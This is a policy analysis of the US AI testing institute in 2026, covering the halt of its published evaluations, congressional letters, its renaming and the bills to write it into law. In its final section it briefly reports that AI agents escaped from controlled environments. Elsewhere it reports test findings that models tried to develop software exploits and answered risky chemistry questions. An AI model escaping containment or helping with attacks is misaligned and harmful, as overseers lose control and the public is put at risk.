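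The Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, then directed the institute to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. It expected the institute to keep testing models and working with other agencies, which is hard to reconcile with CNN's account of the ban on meetings. The ban may have been temporary or limited to policy discussions.

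Officials had a reasonable argument for some secrecy. A detailed report on how well a model breaks into computer systems could help an attacker choose a tool, and the Journal linked the halt to fears that models like Mythos could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But the institute could have withheld dangerous details and still published its general conclusions. The pause also outlasted its original justification. The new testing process was due by 1 August, but the Associated Press reported in November that the institute was still not publishing its research.

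The institute did publish some of its work. In July it and its British counterpart released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop ways of exploiting software flaws or carry out offensive cyber operations. The order had moved the subject of cyber capability into a classified process, but officials evidently did not treat all such findings as secret. They may have considered this one less sensitive because outsiders could download and test Kimi K3. The British institute's involvement may also have made the assessment harder to hold back.

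Three months later, Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to developers, released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. Scale had built it with the institute under a research agreement from February 2025, and the government had chosen the subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem's 600 questions concern chemistry that could serve either useful or harmful purposes. Of the approximately 30 frontier models Scale tested, the best answered roughly 67 percent correctly, and models usually answered even when they recognized that the information might be dangerous. In November the institute also published a draft guideline on measuring how much AI helps people with such tasks.

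After the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models in June, the company publicized a more favorable finding from the institute. According to Mitchell, Anthropic announced that the institute's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The researchers may well have thought so, but the public heard their opinion from the company they had tested, at a time when the institute could not publish the evidence behind it.

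The institute could therefore still inform the public through guidance, a foreign partner or a company, but none of these provided the institute's own full assessment of a leading American model.

### Letters from a Republican and a Democrat

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked about the halt in a letter dated 26 June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), although the Associated Press dated Congress's questions to August. The letter that drew most attention in August came seven weeks after Budd's, on 13 August. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote it as the senior minority member of the House select committee on China (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

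| | Budd | Khanna |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser | Lutnick |
| Request | Let the institute continue its work and, "to the extent possible", publish it | Explain the directors' departures, the deleted agreements and the halt; say how Commerce will assess Chinese models |
| Main grounds | Published research helps American developers compete and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models | Chinese models are catching up and could spread propaganda while the institute has no permanent leader |
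| Attitude to the administration | Supports its security efforts and the NSA's role | Blames it for instability at the institute |
| Deadline for a reply | None | 1 September |

Budd kept his request modest. He accepted that the NSA should have a role and suggested that it work with the institute. His press release, Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), was firmer than the letter. Its headline called for the institute to resume publishing, without the letter's qualifier "to the extent possible," which an official could satisfy by deciding that very little was possible.

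Khanna asked more pointed questions, seeking specific justifications for each decision and asking whether the institute would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. Trump's own AI Action Plan had directed the institute to study this and publish its findings where appropriate, and the institute had done so in its 2025 report on DeepSeek. Citing the South China Morning Post, Khanna wrote that the institute's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included such findings. He weakened his case slightly by saying in one place that Fall had resigned and in another that the White House had ousted him. Axios and MeriTalk both reported a resignation.

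Despite their different tones, both men based their arguments on competition with China. This was sensible, since the administration had praised the institute's work on Chinese models. But it let officials respond easily without resuming the institute's other reports. They could release an assessment of a Chinese model, as they did with Kimi K3 a month after Budd's letter, and still keep findings about American models private.

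Neither legislator mentioned that the agreement accompanying the 2026 spending law had directed NIST to publish regular assessments of Chinese models. Citing that instruction would have let them ask why officials were ignoring Congress, instead of only requesting openness.

Budd and Khanna may have received private replies, but by 8 November neither had obtained the main change he wanted. The institute was not publishing its assessments and still had no permanent director. The Kimi K3 report was at most a partial success for Budd, and it could easily have appeared without his letter.

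### A third name and a shorter path to the White House

The institute changed names again in the autumn, and by 12 October it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST had already removed "safety" from the name of the institute's consortium in May, so neither name now included the word.

The latest renaming probably had little to do with the institute itself. It seems to have followed the president's vocabulary, whereas Lutnick's 2025 renaming came with a new mission. RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026), from an entertainment news site, describes an executive order that directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI" where the law allowed. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's main web page on AI, had its new title by 30 September 2026.

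A planned change in who supervised the staff mattered more. On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration intended to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute about six months earlier, according to Reuters's summary of the article. Burns was removed around that time, though the report does not connect the two events.

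The invitation explains some of what happened in June, because Cairncross was already helping to run the institute, with the secretary's consent, when he told it to stop publishing. Budd had therefore written to the two officials best placed to reverse the decision. Khanna had written to the secretary, who was legally responsible for the institute but had given away part of his control over it.

A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to the people making AI policy. On 8 November the Associated Press reported a looser arrangement, citing two former officials who said institute staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The three officials may have moved by then, or the administration may have changed whom they answered to without moving them.

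Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could politicize decisions on subjects from cybersecurity to biological weapons. They also feared that officials would soften findings to please technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, which had helped lead the April 2024 funding letter, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to serve the public. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, worried that treating model safety as a national security issue would hide decisions from the public and push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

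Defenders of the change thought it could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. They were right about prominence, since the institute was not closely involved when officials restricted Anthropic's models in June, and officials who worked beside Kratsios and Cairncross would be more likely to be heard. Transformer reported that Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of the British institute, advises the prime minister on AI, so a testing office can be close to a head of government and still do respected work.

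Unlike the American institute, the British one had kept publishing. Moving the American staff under one of the officials who had reportedly ordered the halt would make it harder for them to publish anything he disliked. The move could also leave the rest of the American institute with less experienced leadership. CNN put its staff at roughly 30, so the three officials would be about a tenth of them and among the most senior.

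### Why supporters had so little influence

Letters had little influence on these decisions, partly because officials could ignore them with almost no consequences. Officials could replace Burns or stop a report without a vote, so legislators had nothing to block. Senators had also lost an opportunity to bargain over NIST's leadership when Raman took office on 30 June.

Even Senate pressure stronger than a letter does not always work. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, placed a hold on Trump's first nominee to lead CISA because he wanted the agency to release a report on telecommunications security. CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir’s LoSapio to head CISA* says that the nominee withdrew in April and that Wyden was still waiting for the report in late October. Other senators had also placed holds, but Wyden helped block an appointment, which neither letter writer did.

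Congress could have applied pressure through funding, but cutting the institute's budget would have hurt the staff whose work Budd and Khanna wanted to see. Appropriators could have threatened the budgets of Cairncross's or Kratsios's offices instead. Republicans would then have had to confront their own president over a small institute, and Khanna's party did not have the votes to do it alone.

Companies had more direct influence because they supplied the models. Many in the industry thought the institute should be their main contact in government, according to Gold, and OpenAI urged officials to strengthen it the week before news of the halt broke. Yet the accounts from CNN, Gizmodo and the Associated Press mention no developer publicly objecting to the halt or withholding a model because of it, though a company may have complained privately. Transformer's sources said testing continued,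 so officials apparently kept the cooperation they needed.

Developers did object publicly when the government restricted their products. Anthropic called the export controls on its models overblown, and OpenAI criticized a White House request to limit the release of its most advanced model to approved partners. Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic after about two weeks, and OpenAI later released its model widely, though the companies' complaints may not have been decisive.

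Executive Order 14409 had also changed under pressure from someone with close ties to the industry. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently left his job as the White House's AI adviser, dropped his opposition after officials cut the period to 30 days, the Brennan Center reported. Trump was also concerned that a longer review would slow innovation. An outsider could influence the White House that spring, but this one was a trusted individual objecting to a delay that would have cost developers money.

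Publication offered developers much less. They could learn the results of a government test without customers and competitors seeing them. They could also hire outside evaluators, whom the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were promoting by the autumn, and limit those evaluators' access. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing would play if companies relied on such arrangements. One advantage to the public of an institute that could publish would be that the tested company did not control the report.

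Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections, and from January 2027 their committee chairs will be able to call hearings and subpoena documents about the departures and the halt in publication. They could make officials explain those decisions in public, although the administration would still choose the institute's director.

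## The 2026 bills to write the institute into law

In 2026, members of Congress wrote three proposals to establish the institute by statute, but none had become law by the beginning of December. That same year, officials dropped Collin Burns and halted the institute's reports.

Senators Young and Cantwell, again with Hickenlooper and Blackburn, reintroduced their 2024 bill on 26 February as the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The 269-page draft also covers jobs, education and cybersecurity. Two weeks later, Obernolte introduced a much shorter bill about the institute alone, H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).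 The House science committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June.

### Three versions of the institute

The table compares the three. The details of the Senate bill come from FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* and MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The details of the June draft come from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The last column follows the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the replacement text that the committee adopted.

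| | Senate bill | June draft | H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Location | NIST | Commerce Department | NIST |
| Main duties | Voluntary standards, benchmarks, red teaming, detection of synthetic content | Voluntary standards, evaluations, licensing of private auditors | Voluntary testing agreements, evaluations of American and adversary models, support for standards |
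| Money | No figure reported | $100 million a year for fiscal 2027–2029, plus fees | $20 million a year for fiscal 2027–2032 |
| Hiring | Wider authority to hire technical experts | Experts at pay above the usual federal scale | Up to 15 experts, paid as much as the vice president |
| Director | Secretary appoints | Secretary appoints | Secretary appoints, through the head of NIST |
| Publishing evaluations | No duty reported | No duty in the summary | Director may publish |
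| Expiry | None reported | Preemption ends after three years | Everything ends after five years |

The Senate bill's entry for the director is based on DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), which traces the June draft's provisions on the institute to that bill.

H.R. 9363 would change "Standards" to "Security" in the institute's name but keep the abbreviation CAISI. A clause at the end of the bill still uses the old name by mistake.

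The June draft would change the institute most. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire private auditors to check their safety plans, and the institute would grant and could revoke the auditors' licenses. Companies could no longer avoid the institute's influence by declining to cooperate. H.R. 9363, by contrast, expressly denies the director any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority.

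None of the sponsors was trying to restore the institute as it was in 2023. Young's office said in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* that the new Senate bill reflected Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the institute. H.R. 9363 focuses on risks to national and economic security. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, proposed adding assessments of child safety but withdrew the amendment, according to the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*. The committee accepted her amendment on research into how AI systems reach their results, and others on standards for AI agents and on trends in AI that conducts its own research.

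A statute like this would protect much of Lutnick's mission for the institute from the next administration. Supporters who had wanted the institute to work on discrimination would gain little from it.

### Obernolte's case for a permanent body

At a hearing in January, Obernolte explained why he wanted a statute. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* quotes him as saying it is "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency". He said that the institute had done many of the same things under Biden and Trump, and that the government needed a body with a long-term mission. He also thought the institute's evaluations would give tools to the regulators of particular industries.

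Lutnick had kept the existing agency, so Obernolte's argument is stronger as a case for continuity than as a complaint about duplication.

His own bill, H.R. 9363, would provide that continuity only temporarily. If Trump signed it in December 2026, it would carry the institute through the change of president in January 2029. It would expire in December 2031, about two months into fiscal 2032, the last year for which it authorizes money. To cover the next possible handover, in 2033, Congress would have to renew it.

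Kratsios told the January hearing that codification was an "important part of the larger AI agenda". He wanted the institute to focus on standards, which he considered NIST's strength. His support made a statute more likely, but the administration would give up little under a law that let the secretary choose the director.

### Twenty million dollars or a hundred

H.R. 9363 would have authorized $20 million a year for the institute, twice its recent appropriation but $7 million less than the Trump administration had requested for fiscal 2027.

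Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" at the committee session and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he thought the institute would have too many responsibilities for the smaller sum. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet know how much the institute needed. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee and co-sponsored the bill, supported an increase but wanted to authorize the institute "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million, according to FedScoop.

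All three therefore wanted more money and put off choosing an amount. Babin did not say whose opposition he feared. He may have been thinking of Republicans outside the committee who would object to multiplying a small office's budget by ten.

The $100 million figure also came from the June draft, which would give the institute much more to do. The institute would license auditors and receive reports of serious incidents, and it could collect fees from auditors and large developers. H.R. 9363 would not have it license auditors or receive incident reports, so the case for $100 million is weaker under that bill.

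*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes $100 million as "an order of magnitude above" the institute's current $15 million appropriation. The $15 million probably combines the $10 million appropriation with half of the institute's technology loan. Lofgren may have had the loan in mind when she proposed and then withdrew an amendment on "reimbursement of loans".

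Obernolte withdrew another amendment that would have lifted the cap of 15 technical experts. Fifteen experts would be a large addition to a staff of roughly 30. But the cap is badly worded, because it applies to everyone the secretary appoints "under this subsection", which also covers the institute's ordinary employees. The sponsors presumably meant to limit only the highly paid experts, though a strict reader could apply the cap to the whole staff.

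Kratsios told the committee in July that the institute needed more resources but did not commit to a figure. He wanted to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" testing models, whereas in January he had emphasized standards. Obernolte told him the institute would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year".

### The supporters of 2026

FedScoop reported that SIIA, ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI were among the Senate bill's early supporters. SIIA's statement, in the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), called on Congress to "empower NIST and its subagency" and named the institute. In March 2025 SIIA had helped write to Lutnick about cuts at NIST without mentioning the institute. By February 2026 defending the institute by name carried much less risk, because the White House had given it work and Kratsios had endorsed a statute. This is some evidence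 that supporters back the institute when those in power do.

OpenAI endorsed the Senate and House bills in 2024, and in June 2026 it urged officials to strengthen the institute. It was not among the three supporters FedScoop named, but FedScoop did not claim its list was complete. A stronger institute is compatible with any of the three texts, so OpenAI's request does not show which it preferred.

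The House Science Committee listed 11 endorsements for the 2024 House bill, four of them from developers of general-purpose models. ITI, Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University also endorsed it. In 2026, support grew most clearly among House Republicans. Four of the five original sponsors of H.R. 9363 were Republicans, including the chairman of the committee that would vote on it.

Companies may have had bigger lobbying priorities. By 2026 many of them wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and the June draft would partly do that.

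### What preemption would buy

In 2025, Cruz and other advocates of preemption failed to attach it to either the Republican budget law or the annual defense law. In Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank, recalled the main objection, that "you can't preempt something with nothing". Obernolte and Trahan's draft would address that objection by setting national safety rules and giving the institute the money and authority to help run them.

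For three years, states would be unable to enforce laws aimed specifically at how companies develop AI models. They could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, and general laws on civil rights, privacy, copyright and product liability would remain in force. In return, large developers would have to publish safety plans and follow them, report serious incidents, and submit to audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

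Trahan's office argued that the draft would "federalize" leading state laws, meaning that similar rules would apply nationwide, and named frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. It expected to lose fewer existing laws: a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content.

The bargain offers something to both sides. A developer would deal with one set of rules, and people in states with no AI safety law would gain some protection. State attorneys general could enforce the rules and receive confidential audit reports, so the federal government, as Trahan's office put it, "isn't a single point of failure". The institute's supporters would get the largest budget anyone had proposed for it and a role companies could not ignore.

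For three years, a long time in AI, states would give up the power to respond to new dangers in how companies build models. They would also depend on the Commerce Department, whose secretary would choose the institute's director and could write rules setting minimum standards. If a secretary set those standards too low, state attorneys general could enforce them but not replace them with stronger ones.

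It is also unclear how long the safety rules would last. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the audit and transparency requirements would expire after three years, as preemption would, but Trahan's summary mentions an expiry date only for preemption. If both expired together, developers who wanted to keep their protection from state laws would have to accept renewed audits or try to separate the two.

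The bargain could drive away supporters such as the Alliance for Secure AI. The group backed the Senate bill, but its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that the draft's federal framework "does not justify preempting states' ability to pass their own AI safeguards" (Your AI Reference, *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act proposing federal preemption*, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported similar objections from civil society, safety and labor groups, one of which called preemption "a generational mistake". Democrats in Congress disliked the preemption, while Republicans worried that regulation would hold back innovation. The White House was not an easy ally either, since it had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026).

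Yet preemption could bring the institute more committed supporters. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology trade group, told Roll Call in March that companies needed "one national standard". A lobby that badly wants a single standard has a reason to fight for a preemption bill that also authorizes the institute. It has much less reason to fight for H.R. 9363, because few companies would lose much if that bill died. The bill, which won every vote in committee, offers a small testing office and a clause barring governments from using information companies give the office to regulate them.

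Obernolte and Trahan soon pursued the two subjects in separate bills. H.R. 9363 would authorize the institute, and the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, covers audits, incident reporting and a uniform national standard, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). Separating the subjects made authorization easier to support, but it also let companies pursue preemption without helping H.R. 9363.

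*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act after the midterm elections so that it would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. Safety groups would find that version easier to accept, but companies would get much less from it because they most want Congress to override the strictest state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

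### The bills against the events of 2025 and 2026

None of the three texts appears to protect a director from dismissal. H.R. 9363 would require the secretary to appoint a qualified director within three months of the law's passage, but it sets no fixed term and no grounds for removal. Under the bill, the White House could still have pressed Lutnick to drop Burns after four days. The three-month deadline covers only the first appointment, so the long vacancy after Chris Fall's resignation would also have been legal. Neither the summary of the June draft nor press accounts of the Senate bill mention any protection for the director.

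H.R. 9363 protects publication slightly better. Under the bill, the director "may" release evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". A director given an order like the one in June could reply that Congress had left the decision to him, not to the White House. But the secretary could then appoint a more cooperative director. The bill also bars the institute from publishing information supplied by a company without that company's consent, which could give developers a say over reports that rely on it.

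The version that Obernolte introduced, *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would have required the director to publish any standards, guidelines and best practices that the institute helped develop. The committee's replacement text dropped this requirement. Neither version required the director to publish evaluations of models.

The June draft would address secrecy differently, by giving the public and the states sources of information besides the institute. Developers would have to publish their risk assessments when they released a new frontier model, and attorneys general could see the audits. Stopping the institute's reports would then do less damage. But companies would write the public documents themselves and could remove material to protect trade secrets or national security.

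H.R. 9363 would keep the institute inside NIST but, like the 2024 bills, would not stop officials from lending a few senior people to the White House or asking staff to report there informally. The secretary could study moving the institute, but only to another part of the Commerce Department. The June draft would fix the institute's place in Commerce less firmly. Trahan's office described NIST as one of the bodies the institute would "collaborate with", which suggests that the institute might sit outside NIST.

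Under H.R. 9363, the director "shall be included in any interagency process" on AI policy that the president's staff convene, and may send assessments directly to the National Security Council. CNN reported that in spring 2026 officials told the institute to stay out of meetings with other agencies. The bill would have made it unlawful to exclude the director from a White House process on AI. A guaranteed place in those discussions would also have weakened the argument that senior staff had to move to the White House to be close to policymaking.

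The three bills would have done less about the events of 2025. Each would set the institute's name in law, as the 2024 bills would have, but the sponsors wrote the new bills around the mission Lutnick chose. H.R. 9363 would also require an annual report to Congress on the institute's priorities and staff shortages. Members could have learned from the report about staff losses like those threatened in February 2025, but it would not have prevented them.

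### The position in December 2026

In August, Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, still listed the June committee vote as the latest action on H.R. 9363. No vote by the full House has been reported since. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills after AI agents had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

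The year-end defense bill was the most plausible route into law, as it had been in 2024. UIDP, a membership group for universities and companies, predicted in June that Congress would split the Great American AI Act into several bills and put a few provisions into the defense bill. Congress had not finished that bill by 1 December. H.R. 9363 was in some ways a good candidate for inclusion, since it had unanimous committee support and created no regulations. But after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, House leaders of both parties showed more interest in adding limits on AI chip exports.

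Cruz could also be an obstacle again. He chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January and helped keep the institute out of the 2024 defense bill. He has repeatedly tried to pass preemption, so he might ask for it in return for accepting the institute, although this is a guess.

An appropriation could help the institute sooner than the bill, but it would not establish the institute in statute. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and another of the bill's original sponsors, said in June that he was already "securing additional funding" for the institute in the fiscal 2027 spending process (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

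H.R. 9363, the Senate bill and the FRONTIER Act will expire when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes them or puts their text into another law. The new Congress will be friendlier to some of their sponsors. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Cantwell and Lofgren, who both sponsored 2024 bills to authorize the institute, are the senior Democrats on the committees that would write the next bills. Cruz will therefore probably lose control of the Senate version.

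Democrats could use those committees to add what the 2026 texts lack, such as a fixed term for the director or a duty to publish evaluations. They would need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. They would also need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses, and the statute Kratsios endorsed in January would leave the Trump administration in control.
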